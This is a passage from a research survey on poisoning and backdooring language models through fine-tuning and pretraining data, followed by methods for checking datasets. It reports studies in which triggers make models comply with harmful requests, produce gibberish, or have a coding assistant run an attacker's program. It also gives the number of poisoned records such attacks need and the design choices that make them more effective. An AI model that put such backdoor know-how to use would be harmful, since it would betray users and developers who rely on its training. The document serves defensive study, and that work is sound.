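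With 125 false explanations among 2,600 correct examples, the model's accuracy on fever fell by only about one point. Xie and colleagues conclude that the attack needs both a minimum number and a minimum share of false examples. Adding more than 125 false explanations to the smaller set made the attack less selective. With 250, accuracy fell more on other subjects than on fever.

The fever results are also uncertain because 183 questions is a small test. If the accuracies of 79.8% and 71.6% are treated as independent, they are less than two standard errors apart. A second experiment, on inflammation, had 577 test questions and gives firmer support. In that experiment, 250 false examples (16.1%) lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 80.6%, a drop of about three standard errors. Accuracy on other questions fell by 3.5 points.

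According to the paper's abstract, the attack works only if the training data contains no correct examples on the same subject. In the detailed results, however, correct examples seem to help only gradually. Accuracy on fever was 70.5% when 50 of the 1,300 correct examples were about fever, and 73.8% when 200 were. Fever appears in 6.4% of the original training questions, which would be about 83 in a set of 1,300, so an ordinary mix of questions might give little protection.

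Correct answers could do similar damage. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on correct but very long explanations, its accuracy on fever fell to 68.9%, lower than after fine-tuning on the 125 false answers. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training weakens what a model had already learned. A hospital whose model gets worse after fine-tuning therefore can't assume that someone tampered with the data.

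The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, was unaffected by up to 500 false examples. It initially scored only 65.6% on fever, and Xie and colleagues suggest that it had too little medical knowledge to corrupt. The experiments didn't test models larger than these. The models also had to choose an answer before explaining it, so the results show that false explanations in training can lead to wrong choices, but not that the models reasoned their way to those choices.

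Models that write out their reasoning before answering may respond differently to planted falsehoods. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) points out that sound reasoning often contains false starts, so planted faulty steps can be hard to spot in the training data. But it also finds that these models often correct a planted step before they reach an answer.

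The first experiment does not show that false answers are harmless, because its 125 false answers concerned many different facts and most of the test questions were about other facts. The clinic's forty methotrexate records, by contrast, all repeated the same error, and a patient's question would be about the fact they got wrong.

### Steering a whole task

An attacker may want to influence everything a model writes for a certain purpose, such as every referral letter or product comparison. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such attacks and tested 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. The attacker aimed to make a model insert a chosen word, or any word from a chosen category, whenever it performed one task.

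The clean part of the training data had 1,000 examples, 50 from each of 20 ordinary tasks. To these the researchers added 10 poisoned examples of a further task, which was writing a poem from a title, turning a list of facts into a story, or expanding a summary of an event. The planted content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. They then measured the attack success rate, which here is the share of poems or stories that contained the planted content, and looked for the same content in answers to 50 other tasks:

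spillover rate = answers to other tasks with the planted content ÷ all answers to other tasks tested

Finally, they compared each poisoned model with the original on three general benchmarks to see how much of its usefulness remained.

On the poems, the attack success rate averaged 38.8% across all models and versions of the attack. All but one of the models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable configuration, and Qwen-3-8B reached 91.5%. Spillover averaged 0.47% and peaked at 6.6% for any one model and attack. Benchmark scores changed by one point on average and by no more than 3.4 points. Model size made no consistent difference.

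The design of the attack mattered more. Mentioning the planted word five times in each poisoned example, instead of once, roughly doubled the success rate. The rate also fell sharply as the requested length increased. With a single mention of one fixed word, it averaged 33.7% for texts of 100 words, 26.0% for 500 and 11.4% for 1,000.

Some models learned a general rule from very few examples. The ten poisoned examples for the "year" category contained seven different years, but the poisoned models produced 39 on average, most of which were not in the poisoned data. With five mentions per example, the year attack succeeded 77.9% of the time. The equivalent attack with people's names succeeded 12.7% of the time, and the models mostly repeated two or three names from the examples. A reviewer who found one planted year and searched the model's answers for it would miss most of the effect.

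The 1% figure for poisoned data needs the same caution as the clinic's 0.2%. The 20 clean tasks did not include the one under attack, so all ten of the model's training examples for that task were poisoned. A company with hundreds of clean examples of the same task might see a much weaker effect, as Xie and colleagues' results with correct fever questions suggest. The attack is most relevant when a company buys or downloads a small dataset to add one new function to its product.

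Sun and colleagues' claim that the poisoned examples are indistinguishable from ordinary ones is hard to accept for the version of the attack that used one fixed word. Its training examples printed that word in capital letters, sometimes five times in a poem, and anyone who read the ten examples would probably ask why. The versions that used a whole category would be harder to notice.

The benchmark also compared training methods, and the average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA concentrates the poisoned signal in a small number of weights. But they used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, so part of the gap could come from how much each method changed the model. Developers commonly use higher rates with LoRA, so the comparison is realistic, but it doesn't show that LoRA itself causes the gap.

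It is unclear how well these results apply to medicine or law. A poem that mentions Guatemala for no reason isn't false, and nobody will act on it. Poems also leave a model free to write almost anything. The average success rate fell to 22.0% for expanded summaries and 12.3% for stories built from given facts, where the input was longer and restricted the answer more. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but if it holds, an assistant that summarises long patient notes would be harder to steer than one that answers a short question. Doubling the number of poisoned examples could make up some of the difference, though. In one of the hardest cases, going from ten to twenty raised the success rate from 4.8% to 28.6%.

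Other researchers have already adopted this model of the attacker. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) uses it to develop a method for auditing fine-tuned models.

### Law and finance

The medical experiments have no direct counterpart in law or finance among the studies discussed here. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) suggests that an attacker could put misleading interpretations of cases into a legal fine-tuning set, but this is a hypothetical example.

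The nearest evidence comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who found that legal and financial models rarely gave bad answers unless at least half of the training data was wrong. This is some reassurance against an attacker who can only add a few false records at random.

The experiment is much less reassuring about a targeted attack, because its wrong answers and test questions covered a whole field. An attacker might care about a single point, such as the deadline for filing one kind of claim or the risk of one company's bonds. To test that threat, researchers would plant a consistent falsehood about one legal rule or financial product, vary how many correct records mention that rule or product, and then ask about it in many different ways. Unlike most medical exam questions, legal questions can have different right answers depending on the court and the date. A model that gives last year's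 deadline may therefore have learned it from a poisoned record or from one that was correct when written.

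## Hidden triggers and how many poisoned records they need

A tester can find a planted falsehood by asking about its subject, but a backdoor stays hidden unless the input contains the trigger. Experiments since 2025 suggest that an attacker can plant a backdoor with a small number of poisoned records, even when the dataset is very large.

### Why ordinary answers stay correct

Suppose that some of the clinic's records contain a particular template code, and that all of those give the methotrexate dose as "daily". Imagine a tiny model with only two adjustable weights, a and b, which gives "daily" the probability

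p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where t is 1 if the code is present and 0 if it isn't. With a = −4 and b = 8, the model says "daily" 1.8% of the time without the code and 98.2% of the time with it.

Let y be 1 if a record says "daily" and 0 if it says "weekly". The slope of the loss is p − y for a, and (p − y)t for b. In a sound record t is 0, so the slope for b is 0, and no number of sound records will change b. Poisoned records push both weights up, and sound records push a back down. Training therefore ends with a low value for a and a high value for b, which fits every record in the collection. Clean accuracy stays high because ordinary test questions don't contain the code either.

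A real language model doesn't store the trigger in a separate weight, so clean training records can interfere somewhat with a backdoor. Even so, the backdoor may barely affect the model's behaviour when the trigger is absent. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input rather than a suspicious word. One model's accuracy on trigger-free inputs was 91.68% without the backdoor and 91.01% with it.

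The two-weight model also implies that a backdoor needs sound records to stay hidden, because without them nothing lowers a and the model outputs "daily" for everyone. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a software agent and planted a backdoor for an unauthorised action. The backdoor took hold in 36 runs in which poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, and in 31 of these the agent took the action on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. It also took hold in 27 runs with more poisoned examples than clean ones, but only 7 of these stayed within the 2% limit.

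### The 72 pretraining runs

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and varied the other training conditions.

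The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the dataset. They ran each setting three times, for a total of 72 training runs.

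Souly and colleagues trained the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They had each model continue 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. According to graphs in a summary by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, the increase in perplexity at the end of training with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 520 for the others.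 With 500 documents, the final increases for all four sizes were between about 355 and 460, so doubling the number of documents did not consistently make the gibberish worse.

For this behaviour, then, the minimum lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. The researchers tested no numbers in between.

They also tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They continued pretraining a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights, with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

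### The fine-tuning runs

Fine-tuning matters more to most companies that build specialised models, because they control it and supply the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests normally but comply when the trigger was present. They mixed the poisoned examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 harmless ones, and the attack success rate hardly changed across that range.

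For every poisoned example, the training sets also contained one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. These refusals taught the model not to comply when the trigger was absent, much as correct methotrexate records keep the weight *a* low in the two-weight model. An attacker who could add only the poisoned examples would have to rely on the developer's own safety data to teach this.

The researchers looked closely at one model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't. When they used a similar-looking phrase instead of the trigger, it behaved normally 93% of the time. On ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, the original Llama scored 95%, a version fine-tuned without poison 50%, and the backdoored version 75%. A buyer who compared only the scores of the two fine-tuned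 versions would have picked the backdoored one. The fine-tuning data had evidently damaged both, partly because it contained no multiple-choice questions.

The number needed also depends on the training settings. The GPT-3.5-turbo experiments again planted the switch to German, and raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The number is therefore "near-constant" across different amounts of clean data, but it can vary with the behaviour, model and training method.

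### What this means for a private dataset

If someone slips 250 poisoned records into a company's training data, they make up 2.5% of a collection of 10,000 and 0.025% of a collection of one million. The study predicts similar success in both cases. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, in which n is the size of the training set and k the number of poisoned examples:

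attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

When k is 250, the exponent is so close to zero that the formula gives practically 100% for both collections. It gives 80% at about 35 poisoned examples in the smaller collection and 39 in the larger one. With its rounded constants, the formula seems to reach 80% with fewer poisoned examples than the experiments did, so its trend is more useful than its exact values. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well. The largest set they fine-tuned on had 100,000 clean examples, so the prediction for one million is an extrapolation.

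According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), earlier fine-tuning attacks also regularly worked with small numbers of poisoned examples. A large dataset is therefore poor protection against a simple backdoor.

### Why the share matters for some attacks

Attacks without a trigger behave differently. Yang and colleagues' models gave harmful advice more often as the harmful share of their training data rose. *Layer of Truth* found the same for false facts planted during continued pretraining. The models preferred the false answer 5–9% of the time at a poison ratio of 0.1 and 27–33% at 0.5. Their answers on individual facts often flipped abruptly instead of shifting gradually.

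Competition from clean examples could explain the difference. Suppose that w records give the wrong answer and c records give the right one, and that the model can't tell the two kinds of record apart. If p is the probability it gives to the wrong answer, the total loss is

−w log p − c log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = w/(w + c). Without a trigger, c counts all the sound records on the subject, and it grows with the dataset. With a trigger that appears only in poisoned records, c is zero however large the dataset becomes. The table applies this to an invented drug that appears in about 3% of a hospital's sound records.

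| | 10,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | 250 | 250 |
| Poisoned share | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| Sound records on the drug | 300 | 30,000 |
| Best-fitting chance of the wrong answer, no trigger | 45% | 0.8% |
| Best-fitting chance of the wrong answer, with trigger | 100% | 100% |

This explanation is an interpretation that none of the studies discussed here tests directly. Researchers could test it by adding records that contain both the trigger and the correct answer, then measuring how many more poisoned records the attack needs.

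The calculation also leaves out how often a model has to see the pattern to learn it. It gives 100% for a single poisoned record with a trigger, so it can't explain why 100 documents failed. It also can't explain why extra correct examples on other subjects weakened the attack in Xie and colleagues' fever experiment. Training on those examples changed weights they shared with the false ones, even though the two didn't contradict each other.

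*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect. When only the poisoned examples had a trigger, the models were misaligned only when the trigger was present. In some of the paper's other experiments, however, adding clean data to only 50 poisoned examples didn't raise the rate of misaligned answers.

### Replications with other behaviours

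In 2026, Pallakonda and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning test with a backdoor that triggers their unauthorised action, a more complicated behaviour than producing gibberish or changing language. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. Across 161 runs, no backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. The proportion of examples that were poisoned had no consistent relationship with success.

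This supports the view that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share of the training data. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so the result is weaker evidence about very large datasets. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with the same data had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, but their final losses were almost identical, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the difference.

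Other tests found no simple link between a model's size and how well a backdoor works. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several backdoors on models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. One that removed a model's refusals worked 72% to 82% of the time at 8 and 12 billion weights but poorly at 4 billion or fewer. Another, which changed the sentiment of answers, worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion but failed at 7 and 70 billion. When Li and colleagues repeated several published attacks, they also found that success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise steadily with size.

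### A command-line assistant

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a coding assistant, and is the hardest test so far of whether 250 documents are enough. The researchers built assistants that turn a user's request into commands for a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then gave the models clean further training like that a commercial product might receive. The planted behaviour was to run an attacker's program on the user's machine.

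In the main experiments, 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned. One trigger was a kind of file path that could appear in an ordinary request. With this trigger, the finished 4-billion-weight assistant produced the harmful command for 50.9% of requests in a single attempt, and for 92.7% at least once in 32 attempts. The other trigger, an unusual string of characters in text that the assistant read, worked for only 1.8% of requests in a single attempt and 10.5% in 32.

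Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the finished assistants never produced the harmful command.

With 250 poisoned documents, however, the attack failed in all five runs. The figures in the paper imply that these documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, so the two results are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison is with 2,500 of the shorter documents, which contain about 500,000 tokens. Even with that many, and 32 attempts at each request, the attack succeeded on no more than 1.4% of requests.

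The results at smaller doses don't show whether the number of poisoned records or their share of the training data matters more for this behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the unusual string as the trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from one run, and results varied widely between runs even in the main experiments.

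The success rate also depended on how the poisoned documents were written. At the same 0.1% share, writing them differently cut it from 92.7% to 3.2%. The table lists the numbers from these studies.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples or documents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German, in fine-tuning | 50–90 | Above 80% success |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Wrong category for inputs of a certain length | 90 | 91% average success |
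| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, in pretraining | 250 | Success at all four sizes |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Unauthorised action, in fine-tuning | About 1,000 | Commonly above 90% success |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command, in pretraining | 2,500 | At most 1.4% success in 32 attempts |

More complicated behaviours seem to need more poisoned records, though the studies also differ in their models and training methods. The figure of 250 documents is best read as the number needed for a very simple backdoor. Hu and colleagues' attack also used one fixed command, and they didn't test the subtler danger of an assistant that writes a different security flaw into each program it edits.

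### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues tested whether backdoors fade, though they didn't put their pretrained models through realistic later training. When they continued pretraining the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had arranged the poisoned examples. They found no clear rule for this. In the Llama experiments, they fine-tuned on all the poisoned examples first, then on clean ones. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero.

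Examples that opposed the planted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that switched to German after the trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, although none contained the trigger. The same method brought the rate close to zero in the 6.9-billion-weight model. But the researchers knew what the backdoor did, and a company that didn't suspect a backdoor would have no reason to train against it.

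Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived far more training. The assistants went through fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, then training on safety preferences, then training on command-line tasks. For the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-weight model's success rate was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages. It had averaged only 30.2% straight after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation, so testing the base model alone would have understated the danger.

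Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training taught the assistant to use its tools without correcting the association it had already learned. This would fit the GPT-3.5-turbo result, where the training opposed the planted behaviour. A hospital or law firm that fine-tunes a poisoned base model faces a similar problem, because its records are unlikely to include examples that correct a behaviour the organisation doesn't know about.

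### Medical images, fraud and malware

None of the studies discussed here measured a backdoor in a medical imaging model or in a fraud or malware detector. Abtahi and colleagues' lung cancer example, with 250 poisoned images among a million, is hypothetical, and Souly and colleagues tested only language models, so neither paper shows how many poisoned X-rays an imaging model would need. The closest measured case is Gu and colleagues' work on traffic signs.

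For fraud and malware, the nearest evidence comes from language models that sort text into categories. *MetaBackdoor* reports a 99.5% attack success rate on news topics. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor that caused wrong classifications worked almost every time on models with 1 and 4 billion weights, but only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. A company that uses a language model to screen insurance claims or suspicious messages could plausibly face the same attack. But many fraud detectors are not language models and work from tables of transactions, and these experiments don't show how many poisoned records it would take to backdoor one.

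## Checking the data before training

A team that has gathered records for a specialised model can check them in roughly the order shown below. Rules and expert sampling need only the records. Confident learning, spectral signatures and data attribution also need a trial model, which the team trains on the records, examines and then discards.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
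| Rules | The records and a list of rules | Records that break a rule |
| Expert sampling | A selection of records | Examples of errors and an estimated error rate |
| Confident learning | Labels, and a trial model's predictions | Labels that are probably wrong |
| Spectral signatures | A trial model's internal representations | A score for how unusual each record is |
| Data attribution | A trial model and one of its answers | Records ranked by their effect on that answer |
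| Second language model | Records and instructions for reviewing them | A verdict on each record |

None of these checks covers faults inherited from the base model. In tests for their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that defences at one stage of the process rarely worked against attacks at another.

### Rules

A rule defines what a valid record can contain, and a program tests every record against it. Rules are easy to apply and understand, but each one catches only the faults its author thought of. The examples in this table are invented.

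| Rule | A fault it would flag | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A blood pressure with a letter in it | A well-formed reading from another patient |
| Unit | Paracetamol 500 g | 500 mg where the doctor ordered 1,000 mg |
| Plausible range | Methotrexate 150 mg | Methotrexate 15 mg, but daily |
| Dates | A discharge before the admission | Advice that has since gone out of date |
| Duplicates | The same note exported twice | The same false claim in new words |
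| Conflicts between records | A note says "daily" and the prescription says "weekly" | Both say "daily" because both came from the faulty export |

A rule that flagged every arthritis record pairing methotrexate with "daily" would find all forty of the clinic's bad records in seconds. Someone would first have to think of checking for methotrexate, so a pharmacist should help write the rules.

Even data in a fixed format, such as a US Social Security number, can be hard to find in scanned documents. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which researchers use to train and test models that sort documents by type. Four standard tools for detecting personal data found between 70% and 97% of the documents that contained a Social Security number. They missed numbers whose label was in a column heading far above,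 and numbers with no label.

Finding duplicates also takes more than a search for identical files. Two scans of one page differ in thousands of pixels, and two copies of a form letter differ in the name and date. Larson and Leach first used a model to pick the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then compared the details of the images and the wording. On pairs they had judged by hand, the program found 82.9% of the real duplicates and reported no false ones. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the program on the same pairs. The pairs also all came from the model's suggestions, so any duplicates the model missed weren't counted.

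The program found that 35.2% of the test pages had a copy or near-copy among the training pages. Repeating a record that contains an error gives the error extra weight in training, and training records that reappear in the test set make a model look better than it is. But many valid clinical notes share a template, so a hospital that deleted every near-copy would also lose good records.

The best measurements of a rule check come from research on software code. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, replaced secure code in a training set with code that did the same job but had a security flaw. She then ran Semgrep, a scanner that checks code for known unsafe patterns. When 60 of the 1,200 examples were poisoned, Semgrep flagged 35 of those 60, along with 80 sound examples. Its recall (the share of bad records that a check flags) was therefore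 58%, and its precision (the share of flagged records that are bad) was 30%.

Precision would be far lower at the poison rates an attacker might use. On a clean set, Semgrep flagged 91 of 1,200 examples, or 7.6%. With that false alarm rate and a recall of 60%, a scan of 100,000 records that included 250 poisoned ones would flag about 150 poisoned records and 7,600 sound ones, so only about one flag in 50 would be correct. The same arithmetic applies to any automatic check when bad records are rare. None of the studies discussed here tested rule checks on medical or financial records.

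### Expert sampling

Experts can recognise errors that no rule describes, but they can't read everything. If they read a share f of the collection, recognise a share q of the bad records they read, and the collection contains k bad records, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − fq)^k

The table applies this to a collection of 100,000 records.

| Bad records | Share that reviewers recognise | Chance of finding one in a random 1,000 | Records to read for a 95% chance |
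|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | All | 92% | 1,200 |
| 250 | One fifth | 39% | 6,000 |
| 20 | All | 18% | 13,900 |
| 20 | One fifth | 4% | 69,600 |

The chance of finding bad records depends as much on how often reviewers recognise them as on the size of the sample. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which people looked for errors planted in Chinese financial documents. They caught 61% of simple mistakes such as impossible dates, 45% of errors that required financial knowledge, and 44% of contradictions and faulty calculations. The test seems to have been small, with perhaps a hundred errors. At a recognition rate of 45%, reading 1,000 records gives a 68% chance of finding at least one of the 250.

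Random sampling is inefficient when the errors concern one subject. A random sample of 1,000 of the clinic's 20,000 records would contain about two of the forty bad ones, and a reviewer might dismiss them as isolated slips. Searching for "methotrexate" and reading all sixty records that mention it would take two hours, at two minutes each, and would make the pattern obvious. A team should therefore draw part of its sample by subject, starting with the subjects where a mistake could do the most harm.

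Samples can also understate the error rate. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated from 16,000 training pages that 9.8% had a wrong or ambiguous label. When seven student volunteers checked every page over about two years, the figure for the same part of the collection was 10.45%, a larger difference than chance would explain. This is possibly because some errors are only apparent across many documents. For example, the reviewers realised that press releases were split between two categories only after seeing many pages.

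Reviewers also disagree with one another. On 1,500 of the pages, their agreement had a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For medical fine-tuning data, *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset* (Nazar, Nazar and colleagues, 2025) recommends training the reviewers and measuring their agreement in a trial round before the real scoring. It adds that no established evaluation method suits all medical datasets.

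### Confident learning

Confident learning looks for labels that contradict what a model has learned from other records. The team divides the records into, say, five parts, trains a model on four and has it predict the labels in the fifth. It repeats this until every record has a prediction from a model that never trained on it. Here are ten invented X-rays:

| X-ray | Label | Probability of pneumonia | Probability of clear | Confident prediction |
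|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pneumonia | 0.95 | 0.05 | Pneumonia |
| B | Pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.10 | Pneumonia |
| C | Pneumonia | 0.80 | 0.20 | Pneumonia |
| D | Pneumonia | 0.70 | 0.30 | Pneumonia |
| E | Pneumonia | 0.10 | 0.90 | Clear |
| F | Clear | 0.05 | 0.95 | Clear |
| G | Clear | 0.10 | 0.90 | Clear |
| H | Clear | 0.15 | 0.85 | Clear |
| I | Clear | 0.60 | 0.40 | None |
| J | Clear | 0.85 | 0.15 | Pneumonia |

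Each class has a threshold, which is the average probability that the model gives to that class on records with that label. For pneumonia it is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.10)/5 = 0.69, and for clear it is 0.65. A prediction is confident if its probability reaches the threshold for its class. If both classes reach their thresholds, the more probable one counts. The program then counts the labels against the confident predictions:

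| | Confidently pneumonia | Confidently clear |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pneumonia | 4 | 1 |
| Labelled clear | 1 | 3 |

In the simplest version, the program flags E and J, the two records where the model confidently disagrees with the label. The model also disagrees with the label of I, but not confidently enough for a flag. To estimate the total number of wrong labels, the program scales the counts in each row so that they add up to the number of records with that label. That gives 1 wrong label out of 5 in the first row and 1.25 out of 5 in the second, or 22.5% overall.

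Confident learning works well when errors are scattered. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method on several sets of labelled images, including CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles. The two methods separated wrong labels from right ones about equally well, and models retrained without the flagged images improved by similar amounts, but a larger share of the images flagged by confident learning had correct labels.

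Confident learning did much worse on the tobacco documents. The full review had found that 11.8% of the labels in the test set were wrong or uncertain. Larson and Leach ran confident learning on predictions from eleven models, and its estimates ranged from 2.0% to 6.0%. It flagged between 10.5% and 22.8% of the bad labels, and 39.7% to 57.1% of the labels it flagged were actually bad. It found the fewest bad labels when it used the most accurate model's predictions.

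The labelling errors in these documents followed a pattern because nobody had defined the categories. Of the documents wrongly labelled as letters that reviewers could assign to another category, 84% were memos. A model trained on such labels learns to call many memos letters, so its confident predictions agree with the errors.

This method would fail on the clinic's methotrexate records for the same reason that noise-tolerant training does. A trial model trained on only those sixty records, and unable to distinguish the wrong ones from the right ones, would give "daily" a probability of 0.67 and "weekly" 0.33 for every record. The average probabilities, which serve as the thresholds, would therefore also be 0.67 and 0.33. Both labels would meet their thresholds, so the confident prediction would always be the more probable label, "daily", and the program would flag the twenty correct records,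 which say "weekly".

A simpler method is to delete the records with the highest loss, on the theory that bad records are harder for a model to learn. Wan and colleagues suggested this for poisoned instructions. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested it on 10,000 examples, 1% of which taught the model to refuse certain requests. Deleting half of the data removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about the same as deleting records at random. This is probably because the model could already refuse requests, so the poisoned examples didn't have unusually high loss.

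### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures need no labels. As a trial model processes a record, it turns the record into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and similar records tend to get similar lists. If the poisoned records share some feature, such as a trigger, their representations may all be shifted in the same direction. With Rᵢ as the representation of record i, and n records, the program calculates:

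average: R̄ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n

centred representation: cᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

main direction: the vector v of length 1 that makes (c₁·v)² + … + (cₙ·v)² as large as possible

score of record i = (cᵢ·v)²

The dot product cᵢ·v measures how far record i lies from the average along the main direction. The team removes or inspects the records with the highest scores.

The method depends on the poison being the largest source of variation. If a share ε of the records is shifted by a distance d, the shift adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. With a shift of 10 and a natural variance of 1, poisoning 5% of the records raises the total variance to 5.75, which may well make this the main direction. Poisoning 0.25% raises it to only 1.25. An ordinary difference, such as that between heart and skin clinics, could easily produce more variance than that, and the program would then give its highest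 scores to unusual heart or skin notes.

Improta tested spectral signatures with three small code models, on the same insecure code used to test Semgrep. The table gives the results for the model on which the method worked best.

| Share of examples poisoned | Semgrep, precision / recall | Spectral signatures, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% / 58% | 14% / 28% |
| 10% | 54% / 61% | 21% / 21% |
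| 15% | 68% / 61% | 42% / 25% |
| 20% | 80% / 62% | 50% / 25% |

Choosing examples at random would give a precision equal to the share of examples that were poisoned, so spectral signatures did two to three times better than chance. Precision with CodeBERT, another of the models, was 3% when 20% of the examples were poisoned, far worse than chance. A related method, activation clustering, divides the representations into two groups and treats one as poisoned. It was so unstable that one version misclassified 61% of the examples in a clean dataset.

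This was a hard test, because the poisoned examples had no trigger and the method was designed for attacks that use one. Better settings might also help, since *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual ones are often not the best for code models. Still, low scores aren't enough to show that a team's data is clean.

### Data attribution

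Data attribution works backwards from an answer to the records that produced it. Training on a record z moves the weights by −(learning rate) × g(z), where g(z) is the list of slopes of that record's loss, one for each weight. If g(a) is the corresponding list for an answer a, the step changes the loss on that answer by approximately:

change in loss = −(learning rate) × g(z)·g(a)

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient of its loss is g(a) = (2, 1) for the answer "daily" and g(z) = (3, 1) for one of the training records. The dot product is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. At a learning rate of 0.01, training on this record lowers the loss on "daily" by about 0.07, which makes the answer more likely. The TracIn method saves copies of the model during training and adds up these effects across them.

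The clinic could ask a trial model about methotrexate, notice that it answers "daily" and rank all 20,000 records by their effect on that answer. The forty bad records should come near the top. But the team needs a suspicious answer to start from, and for a backdoor it would also need the trigger. None of the studies discussed here measures how well attribution finds planted falsehoods in a specialised language model.

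A team with no particular answer to trace can look for wrong labels by calculating each record's effect on its own loss, called self-influence, which tends to be high for mislabelled records. The signal fades once the model has memorised the errors. Li, Fan and colleagues compared pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures, one labelled wrongly and one correctly. After memorisation, self-influence ranked the wrong label as more suspicious in only about three quarters of pairs.

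Their own method did so in 94% to 96%. It ignores the size of the slopes, which shrinks as the model memorises a label, and looks at which weights the record would change most. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" produces a different pattern of changes from pictures of actual dogs. The program flags the picture if the pattern fits better after it changes the label to "cat". On the collections with the most human labelling errors, the method found 31% to 72% of the wrong labels, and at least 94% of its flags were right.

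The method might suit private data, because the owner can calculate a few numbers for each record and send an auditor those numbers instead of the records. But the program learns what a typical example of each label looks like from the labels it is checking, so it would probably fail if most of the labels on a subject were wrong in the same way. The main tests used pictures and the rest used text classification, which is simpler than writing medical advice.

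### Review by a second language model

A language model can read every record, which no team of experts can practically do. In a study by He and colleagues, several models did the same task as the human reviewers, and GPT-4o did best.

| Type of error | GPT-4o, precision / recall | People, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 39% / 79% | 83% / 61% |
| Financial knowledge | 43% / 52% | 85% / 45% |
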